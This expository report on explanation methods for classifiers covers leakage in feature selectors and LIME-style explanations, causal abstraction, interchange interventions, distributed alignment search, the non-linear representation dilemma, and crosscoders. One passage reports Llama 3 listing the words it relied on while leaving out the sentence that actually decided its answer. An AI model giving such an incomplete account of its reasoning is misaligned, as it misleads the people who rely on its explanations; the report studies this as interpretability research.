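The failure is harder to notice when the parts look normal. Suppose every review contains the words "film" and "the", and a program highlights "film" when the classifier's prediction is positive and "the" when it is negative. Anyone who notices the pattern can recover every prediction from the highlighted word, even though neither word affects the classifier.

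Programs can learn such codes without anyone intending it. L2X trains two networks together, a selector that chooses which features to show and a predictor that guesses the label from them. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) let L2X show only one pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified 96.0 per cent of the digits. They then scored the same pixels with EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen pixels, which could not have learned the selector's code. Its accuracy was 11.4 per cent, close to random guessing among ten digits.

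The pixel's position encoded the predicted digit. An image has 784 pixels, so the selector can assign a different pixel to each digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy for such a pair of networks when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features shown. Under these conditions, one feature is always enough for the pair.

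Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turn this into a definition. Let $S$ be the set of features shown, $x_S$ their values and $y$ the label, which for present purposes is the classifier's prediction. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S).$$

In the example, suppose the model predicts "positive" for half of all reviews. The word "film" alone leaves the probability of that prediction at 0.5, but knowing that the selector chose "film" raises it to 1, so the selector leaks the label.

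Feature leakage is the same idea applied to the hidden features $x_{\bar S}$. There is none if

$$p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S).$$

Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with both kinds. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | Shown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
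| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

If we know only that the first feature is 1, the label should be equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1, so showing it reveals the hidden feature and the label. We can identify every row from what the selector shows, although it shows fewer than half of the values.

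They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it shows, so changing a hidden feature or the label must never change that probability. One counterexample therefore proves leakage, but ruling it out requires an argument that covers every possible input.

### Explaining one class at a time

LIME has no selector network, but it does explain each class separately. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call such methods class-dependent and show that they can leak too. Their first lemma concerns explanations computed for the true label. It states that, for some method and some data, the highest-scoring features predict the label better than the complete input does:

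$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x_{\text{top}})\bigr] > \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

The proof is a small example. One feature, $x_1$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability $x_1/2 + 1/4$. If $x_1 = 0.1$, that probability is 0.3. When the label turns out to be 1 anyway, the method hides $x_1$ and shows the constant, which leaves the probability at its average of 0.5. The method makes the true label look more predictable than it was by hiding the evidence against it.

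Someone who wants to know why a classifier made a prediction would normally give LIME the predicted class instead. The prediction is a function of the input, so the explanation can't contain more information about the true label than the input does. A second lemma confirms that the inequality above never holds in this case. But a third lemma shows that individual predictions can still look too certain. In its example, $x_1$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and $x_2$ is 1 with probability 0.5. The predicted class is always the same, and the method shows $x_1$ if it equals 1 and $x_2$ otherwise.

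| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Shown | Probability from shown value | Probability from full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_1 = 1$ | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last row is the most misleading. A reader who doesn't know the selection rule would estimate 0.9 from the shown value. Because the rule depends on hidden features, a reader who knows it could work out that $x_1$ must be 0 and correct the estimate to 0.5.

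Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on heart traces, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge summaries. They gave a growing share of the input parts each method ranked highest to a separate predictor trained on randomly masked inputs. When the explanations used the true label, the predictor did better with the parts selected by many of the methods than with the full input on all three datasets.

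Some of that excess could be the predictor's own error, because it may handle small sets of features better than large ones. Two of the methods that provably can't leak on average also rose slightly above the full-input score, each on one dataset, which gives an idea of the size of this error. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input score by more, so leakage is the likelier explanation for most of the excess.

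The proposed remedy is to reward a set of parts for preserving the classifier's whole distribution of probabilities instead of raising one class. SHAP-KL gives a set $S$ the value

$$v(S) = -D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\bigr),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and divides that value among the parts as SHAP does. If the full input gives two classes 0.5 each, a set that also gives 0.5 each has a value of 0, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a value of about −0.51. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce similar scores in one step. REAL-X, from the 2021 paper, trains a selector against a predictor that has seen only random selections.

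The next table covers explanations of the predicted class. It gives the average log-likelihood of the true label as parts are added, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Heart traces | Retinas | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
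| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | not run |

The remedies clearly help on heart traces, but LIME matches SHAP-KL on the other two datasets. So Jethani and colleagues don't claim that their methods are always preferable when the explanation uses the predicted class. They recommend plotting how much of the classifier's performance each share of the parts recovers. They also consider class-dependent methods legitimate when the class is the same for every input, such as for finding which parts of molecules make them more likely to stop a bacterium growing.

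### Leakage after the parts are fixed

In these experiments, the parts were squares of 32 by 32 pixels, segments of 0.08 seconds and text tokens, none of which depended on the classifier. The leakage came from keeping only the top-ranked parts.

LIME also has this step, since it keeps only $K$ parts. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing only superpixels with positive weights. Suppose a classifier starts from 0.5, adds 0.3 for "superb", subtracts 0.2 for "slow" and subtracts 0.1 for "dull". A review with all three words scores 0.5, but a reader shown only the positive weights would see just "superb" and infer a score of 0.8. Keeping the two largest weights of either sign would add "slow" and reduce the error, but whether "dull" is hidden would still depend on its weight.

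Parts computed from the model can leak its prediction before LIME has fitted anything. For example, if an algorithm groups pixels by the classifier's activations, and photographs labelled "dog" tend to produce four regions while those labelled "cat" tend to produce five, a reader can usually tell the label from the number of regions. Fixing the parts in advance prevents this, but the choice of the top $K$ parts can still leak the prediction. Preventing that leak requires showing every part or choosing which to show by a rule that ignores the hidden ones.

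### Can a selector avoid leaking?

REAL-X was meant to solve the problem for selectors, and it is a big improvement. On handwritten digits, its selections kept 86.7 per cent accuracy under EVAL-X. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays gave it an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. But training the predictor separately removes only the code between the two networks, and the selector still receives the whole input.

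*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each a fair coin flip. The label equals $a$ 90 per cent of the time when $c = 1$, and equals $b$ 90 per cent of the time when $c = 0$. A selector shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, and never shows $c$. Overall, $a$ matches the label 70 per cent of the time, but it matches 90 per cent of the time when the selector chooses it. Even a predictor built without any information about the selector is more accurate on these selections, so EVAL-X can score this selector above one that always shows $a$.

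Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X, when limited to one feature, learned this kind of selection on at least 80 per cent of simulated inputs. Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best trade-off between accuracy and number of features that any leak-free selector could achieve on a problem with ten binary features. L2X, REAL-X and two similar methods all beat it, which is impossible without leakage.

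Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, nevertheless list REAL-X as free of leakage. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as leakage. Their concern is that a predictor may learn to use the filler for hidden features as a signal, for instance by treating a temperature of zero as a code for "warm day". Their method blends each hidden feature with a random draw from its usual values, so the predictor has no fixed filler to recognise. That addresses their concern, but the mask still depends on the whole input, so a person who sees the mask may still learn something from which features it hides.

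Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, meets the strict condition. It reveals features in steps, bases each choice only on what it has already revealed, and never hides a feature again. It therefore makes its first choice without seeing any feature values. Any selector that meets the condition and must show exactly one of two independent features has to choose this way. If it showed the first feature only when that feature equals 1, it would show the second whenever the first is 0, and that choice would reveal the hidden value. SUWR also makes its own predictions from the features it reveals, so using it to explain an existing classifier would mean training it to imitate that classifier.

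### An explanation has to carry some information about the prediction

One could argue that it is not a fault for the representation to contain the prediction. An explanation of $f(x)$ with no information about $f(x)$ would be useless, and LIME's users usually see the prediction anyway.

Puli and colleagues draw a distinction that answers most of this. An explanation can inform a reader through the values it shows or through the choice of what to show, and only the second is leakage. In "not bad film", the words "not bad" are evidence for a positive prediction no matter who picks them, while "film" is evidence only if the reader knows why the program picked it. The harm is therefore that an irrelevant word gets credit for the prediction, not that the reader learns the prediction.

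Puli and colleagues measure the second route separately and subtract it from an explanation's score. They used this method to test the language model Llama 3 on reviews that applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to a film. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the two adjectives. They told the model to list every word it had relied on. In over 70 per cent of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

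Requiring no leakage at all seems too strict for explaining an existing classifier. A program that selects the suspicious spot on a scan must have looked at the rest of the scan first, so its choice reveals something about the parts it doesn't show. Measuring how much the choice contributes, and checking whether the same parts would persuade someone if picked at random, seems more sensible.

The definitions also fail to exclude $x' = f(x)$. This representation has a single entry that is always shown, so the choice of entries reveals nothing and all the information comes from the entry's value. Excluding it requires another rule, that each entry must describe something a person could check in the input without running the classifier. A range fitted to the classifier's predictions can satisfy this rule even if it matches them perfectly, because anyone can check whether a number is at least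 6.2. A learned feature satisfies it only if its label, such as "the text is in French", reliably predicts when the feature is active. If nothing limits the map from activations to entries, the map can perform the classification, and a good fit would then not be evidence about the network.

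## Checking a representation by intervening inside the model

A surrogate can match a classifier's outputs and still misrepresent how the classifier computes them. To check this, researchers change a value inside the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The circuit-tracing experiments did this by suppressing groups of features. Causal abstraction is a general theory of such tests. It treats the explanation as a small algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. The explanation passes if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

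### Two networks that add three numbers

Suppose two networks both compute $a + b + c$. Network 1 first computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$, while Network 2 first computes $b + c$ and then adds $a$. Their outputs are the same for every input, so LIME gives them the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

An interchange intervention can tell them apart. It runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces an internal value with the one the network computes on another input, the source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7).

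| Network | Intermediate value on base | Intermediate value on source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, through $a + b$ | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 2, through $b + c$ | 5 | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

Without the swap, both networks output 6 for the base and 16 for the source, and their outputs would also match on any other input. The swap distinguishes them, but it requires access to the inside of the network and knowledge of where the network stores the intermediate value.

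The identical LIME explanations are correct and complete for someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the three numbers. The difference between the networks matters when editing them. For example, halving the intermediate value on the base input gives 4.5 in Network 1 and 3.5 in Network 2.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are neurons, and the algorithm's are quantities a person can understand, such as $a + b$. An alignment assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, and a function that translates the group's activations into the variable's value. The alignment leaves out neurons that have no counterpart in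 the algorithm.

Let $\tau$ be the translation from the network's state to the algorithm's state, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention $i$ in an agreed set. Real networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and this score is just ordinary accuracy.

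Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If we swap that result into the base run, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer changes to "true".

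A network that follows the algorithm should change its answer too. Geiger and colleagues set a small network's weights by hand to do this, and verified by computer that it matched the algorithm under all the swaps. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for one variable and 531,441 when each variable has its own source.

A swap is a more specific test than deletion. Deleting a value shows whether the network uses it, while a swap has to produce the particular output that the algorithm predicts. The new value is also one that the network computes on some input, which partly answers Kumar and Ahuja's objection that deletion creates unnatural activations. However, combining a value from one input with the rest of the activations from another may still create a combination that no single input produces.

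### LIME as the case with only inputs and outputs

LIME's fidelity is a special case of this framework, as *Causal Abstraction* shows. The only interventions are choices of input, the only thing compared is the output, and both $\tau$ and $\omega$ are identity maps, meaning that they leave everything unchanged. For a classifier $f$, a surrogate $g$ and a set $N_x$ of inputs near $x$, the score is

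$$\frac{1}{|N_x|}\sum_{z \in N_x} \text{Distance}\bigl(f(z),\, g(z)\bigr),$$

where lower is better. The classifier may have a hundred layers and the surrogate may be a decision tree with steps of its own, but the score treats each as a single arrow from input to output.

This definition simplifies LIME by weighting all nearby inputs equally and by assuming that $f$ and $g$ accept the same inputs. LIME's surrogate takes a mask $z'$, so to use identity maps we have to combine the classifier with the decoding step and compare $g(z')$ with $f(h(x, z'))$. The decoding is then part of one of the two models being compared, so the score can't detect a poor choice of words or superpixels.

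Geiger and colleagues conclude that, without further grounding, methods like LIME reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output. The two addition networks support this conclusion. LIME is model-agnostic by design, so this is a limit on what it can show rather than a mistake in the method.

### Finding the directions that hold a variable

A variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries part of another variable. Swapping whole neurons then fails even if the network does follow the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "$p$ and $q$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

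$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose we guess that $h_1$ represents $p$. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping the source's $p$ into the algorithm gives "true and true", which is true. In the network, the swap changes $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. The total is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the network still outputs "false" and the alignment fails. But if we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a total of 0.08, so the network outputs "true", which matches the algorithm.

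Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. The user chooses a layer and decides how many of the rotated coordinates each variable gets. If $R$ is the rotation and $M$ is a matrix that keeps only the coordinates for the variable being swapped, the new activations are

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\bigl[(I - M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + M\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr].$$

The rest of the network then runs on $h^{*}$. With the network's weights fixed, training adjusts $R$ so that the output matches the algorithm's as often as possible. In this report's terms, $R$ is the encoding, $R^{-1}$ is the decoding, and both depend on the model.

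DAS reached 100 per cent intervention accuracy on a network trained for hierarchical equality and on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. The algorithm for the sentence task has one variable, which records whether the first of the two differing words implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal".

For the second result, Geiger and colleagues found that they could split the variable's coordinates into two parts, one for each word's identity. The network had apparently stored the two words separately and not yet computed how they were related. Swapping both identities changes the output in the same way as swapping the relation would, so the score was perfect even though the variable's name was wrong. In the equality network, they could not split the coordinates into the separate shapes, which is better evidence that it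 had computed whether the two shapes matched.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

A rotation can only find a variable that lies along straight directions in the space of activations. *Causal Abstraction* argues that the theory shouldn't assume this, and suggests more flexible invertible maps for cases in which rotations fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, the test no longer distinguishes between algorithms. Any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under five assumptions:

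- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

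The last assumption limits what "any algorithm" means. The theorem lets us match a network that adds to any algorithm for addition, but not to one for multiplication. The other four assumptions are fairly mild for large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though in practice these models seem able to produce every token.

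The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the inputs can be numbered, so can the activations they produce. The map sends each activation to new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. The coordinate assigned to a variable is then enough to look up that variable's value, whatever the variable is.

A swap produces a mixture, with one coordinate from the source and the others from the base. The network never produces such a mixture by itself, so the proof can define which activations it stands for. It uses activations that make the network give the same output as the algorithm would for that mixture. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because a network's output changes continuously, all sufficiently close activations work too, so there are always unused ones left and the map stays invertible.

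A small change to Network 1 shows how this works. If the hidden layer holds only $a + b$ and $c$, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activations but different values of $b + c$. No map from the activations could then recover $b + c$, which breaks the second assumption. Suppose the layer also keeps a copy of $a$ that the network never uses. The activations are now $(a + b,\; c,\; a)$, and the output is still the sum of the first two.

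We can now make Network 1 appear to compute $b + c$ first. After the swap, one coordinate identifies (4, 5, 7) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). The wrong algorithm takes $b + c = 12$ from the source and $a = 1$ from the base, and outputs 13. So we map this mixture of coordinates to the activations (6.5, 6.5, 0), which no whole-number input produces and which make the network output 13. If we do the same for every other mixture, the network passes every test for an algorithm that it doesn't use, because the map calculates $b + c$. The explanation $x' = f(x)$ has the same fault, since its encoding computes the model's output.

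### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They included networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. They compared the identity map, which swaps whole neurons; a linear map, the kind DAS uses; and a reversible neural network, whose depth and width they could vary.

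The hierarchical equality experiments used vectors of four numbers in place of shapes and a network with three hidden layers. With linear maps, intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. When the map was a reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The linear results alone would suggest that the two comparisons are easy to find early in the network and harder to find later. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

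The method did not work with every algorithm. One candidate, which copied the first vector into a variable and computed the rest in a single step, stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small for this case, because the first vector does seem to be present in the activations.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to continue a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and picks the name accordingly. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, intervention accuracy was 100 per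 cent for randomly initialised models of every size, down to 31 million parameters.

Simpler maps were enough as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers got a nearly perfect score at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance on the task, as a useful measure should.

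These results held in three of five further training runs of the same model. Of the other two, one never learned the task. The other learned it, but the researchers found no good alignment, and they suspect that the map's training had failed. A low score can therefore result from a failed search, just as a high one can result from the map performing the computation itself.

### Which restrictions help

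Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, but with more powerful maps, a good score may be no evidence that the network uses the variable. They discuss several possible solutions, none of which is sufficient alone.

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the serial-number trick, and because a linear map can't compute whether two vectors are equal, it can find that result only if the activations already contain it. Linear maps can still isolate some curved representations. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. Other representations seem to be non-linear, such as those that recurrent networks use to store sequences, and a researcher who searches only with linear maps could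 wrongly conclude that the variable is absent.

Allowing linear maps can also let a wrong algorithm pass. Let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be the three activations in Network 1 with its unused copy of $a$. The combination $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ equals $b + c$. Replacing the first coordinate with this combination and keeping $h_2$ and $h_3$ gives a linear, invertible map. Swapping the new first coordinate from 5 to 12 changes $h_1$ to $12 - 3 + 1 = 10$, and the network outputs $10 + 3 = 13$. The wrong algorithm passes every test with a linear map because the map brings the unused copy of $a$ into the calculation.

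No rotation matches every swap. For example, swapping along the direction of $b + c$ gives 10.67 instead of 13. So it matters that DAS uses rotations rather than arbitrary linear maps. But results from rotations may still be unreliable. Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. They also cite earlier work in which such swaps changed a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, and a reply arguing that these illusions may be artefacts of how the researchers evaluated them.

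Another option is to penalize the map's complexity, as LIME's $\Omega$ penalizes a complicated surrogate. The map in the proof would receive a very large penalty, because for the task with three shapes and a single variable it needs a separate entry for each of the 6,561 mixtures. A penalty would also distinguish the trained Pythia model from the untrained one, which needs a much more complex map. But nobody knows how large the penalty should be. If a rotation scores 90 per cent and a two-layer map scores 100, the choice between them depends on how much extra complexity ten points of accuracy justify. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never resolved.

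Running the same search on an untrained network takes little compute and should be routine. If the untrained network also scores 100 per cent, the trained network's perfect score is no evidence that it learned the variable. A lower score from the untrained network shows only that training made the variable easier to find, not which algorithm the trained network uses, so it is worth testing rival algorithms too. Sutter and colleagues tested two equivalent solutions to a logical task. The solutions got clearly different scores with linear maps, particularly in later layers, but both scored nearly perfectly with the reversible network.

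Held-out data can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but whether it does depends on what is held out. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences, and the untrained models still scored 100 per cent. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that were not in the training set, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100 per cent and the linear map did reasonably well.

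That is the best evidence in the paper that these scores can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But testing on new data would not catch every bad map. The test vectors for hierarchical equality were also new, yet the maps still reached 80 per cent on an untrained network. They had apparently learned to compare vectors, which works as well on new data as on old. A convincing test therefore needs both held-out data, to guard against memorising, and a limit on the map's power, to guard against the map computing the answer itself.

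### A benchmark for finding variables

*MIB*, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for this kind of search on language models. One of its two tracks uses interchange interventions to score how well each method isolates a given variable of an algorithm in a model's activations. DAS did best on this track, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's plain neurons.

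The comparison favours DAS, because DAS is trained on the outcomes of swaps, while a sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, without any information about the algorithm. The autoencoder's features may still be useful for discovering variables that nobody has thought of, which DAS cannot do. But the result is discouraging for someone who wants to use learned features as the entries of $x'$, because swapping a feature that seems to stand for a variable may not have the effect that swapping the variable should.

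### How certain is the score?

An intervention accuracy is an average over a sample of swaps, and papers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds one. The method first requires the researcher to state which inputs and which interventions the score is meant to cover. If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, a standard bound says that with 95 per cent confidence the true score lies within

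$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. A margin of five percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

Researchers may check results as they come in and stop once the score looks good, which invalidates this bound. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often somebody checks. The more efficient version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true score. It rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 20. When results vary little, it rules out wrong values quickly, so it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple version in the experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the average to match the original mix.

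Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Several techniques compressed one of its layers from 512 neurons to 256. Each swap replaced the values of a random selection of the remaining neurons. The table shows how often the compressed and original networks agreed. The last column gives the number of tests needed to certify at least 90 per cent agreement when each neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped.

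| Compression | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped | Tests to certify 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the neurons that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 | 64 |
| Merge neurons with linear formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 | 93 |
| Remove neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 | 249 |

The choice of swaps affected agreement far more than the choice of compression method. With half the neurons swapped, no method came near 90 per cent agreement. A paper that reports 99 per cent agreement without saying how severe the swaps were therefore omits the most important fact.

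Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying indirect objects. Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the activations of a few attention heads (the units that move information between words), and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name came back. A set of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent and a set of three recovered 96.4 per cent. Both passed a threshold of 95 per cent, the first after 357 tests and the second after 840.

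Such a certificate doesn't show whether the alignment is good. Suppose an untrained Pythia model, with a reversible network as its map, passed 1,000 new swaps with familiar names. The simple bound would certify an intervention accuracy of at least 95.7 per cent, even though the model can't do the task. Asiaee acknowledges this limit and separates estimating a score from determining whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's real structure.

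## Comparing classifiers and naming their features

Many people who use classifiers don't need to know how a network computes its output, but they may have to choose which of two classifiers to deploy. Explanations can help them choose if both classifiers are described in familiar terms.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They trained the first on the original posts, which contain headers and authors' names. The word "Posting", for example, occurs in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those belong to the atheism group. They trained the second after deleting many words that would not help classify other texts. They then ran both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

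| Training posts | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who chose by accuracy on the held-out posts would pick the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw up to six posts, with up to six important words for each classifier shown side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The study tested two explanation methods and two ways of choosing the posts, with 100 participants for each of the four combinations. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in every setting, and they did better with LIME than with a method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes.

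They also did much better when an algorithm chose the posts than when the choice was random. The algorithm gives word $j$ an importance of

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the word's weight in the explanation of post $i$. It then picks posts one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. The sum makes sense because "Posting" is the same word in every post. Superpixel 7 may be a wolf's ear in one photograph and a patch of snow in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection of images for future work.

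In their other well-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including one husky in snow and one wolf without snow, both misclassified. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after showing them LIME's explanations.

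| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. Snow was also an easy case for superpixels, because it fills whole regions that anyone can recognise.

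### When each classifier has its own parts

The newsgroup comparison works because LIME explains both classifiers using the same words. If one relies on "Posting" and the other on "church", a reader can see the difference. Parts computed from each classifier's own activations don't provide this shared set of features. Suppose two wolf classifiers give identical outputs that depend only on the snow, but the first one's activations join a white wolf and the snow into one region. LIME then highlights "wolf and snow" for the first classifier and only "snow" for the second, because the wolf is grouped with the snow as the person was with the car's wheels. A reader might well trust the first classifier more, although the two behave identically.

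When the features are image regions, a simple fix is to explain both classifiers over both sets of regions. This doesn't work for hidden-layer features, since feature 12 of one network has no counterpart in the other.

Using the same parts doesn't guarantee similar explanations, even for networks that perform about equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) took six pretrained image networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures seem to people, as reported in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They trained ten versions of each add-on and ran LIME with SLIC superpixels, which depend only on the picture. Within each network, the ten versions' maps had an average correlation between 0.76 and 0.88. Correlations between networks were generally low, and the highest was between VGG16 and VGG19, which have very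 similar designs.

Random sampling is unlikely to explain most of this gap, because Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten maps before comparing networks. But the linear surrogates fit the networks only moderately well, with an average R-squared of about 0.44 to 0.60, so some of the difference between maps may come from what the surrogates missed. The high agreement within a network is also less surprising given that all ten versions used the same frozen network and only the add-on changed.

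Some of the disagreement between explanations probably reflects real differences between the networks. People's authenticity ratings correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of image quality, so a network could predict authenticity by measuring quality. After removing the effect of quality, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was almost zero for the two VGG networks (0.01 and 0.03) and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. VGG16 and EfficientNetB3 correlated similarly with the authenticity ratings overall (0.54 and 0.50), but only EfficientNetB3 predicted anything specific to authenticity. Different explanations for these two networks could therefore both be right.

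### One dictionary for two networks

To compare hidden features, researchers train a single dictionary of features on several networks at once. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the sparse autoencoder in this way. It reads the activations of networks A and B on the same text and computes one list of feature activations $a_k$, most of them zero. It then rebuilds each network's activations with a separate set of vectors:

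$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_k a_k\,d_k^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_k a_k\,d_k^B + b^B.$$

A feature that matters only in B should have a $d_k^A$ close to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative length of the two vectors,

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_k^B\rVert - \lVert d_k^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_k^A\rVert, \lVert d_k^B\rVert)}\right),$$

which is 0 for a feature found only in A, 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both, and 1 for one found only in B.

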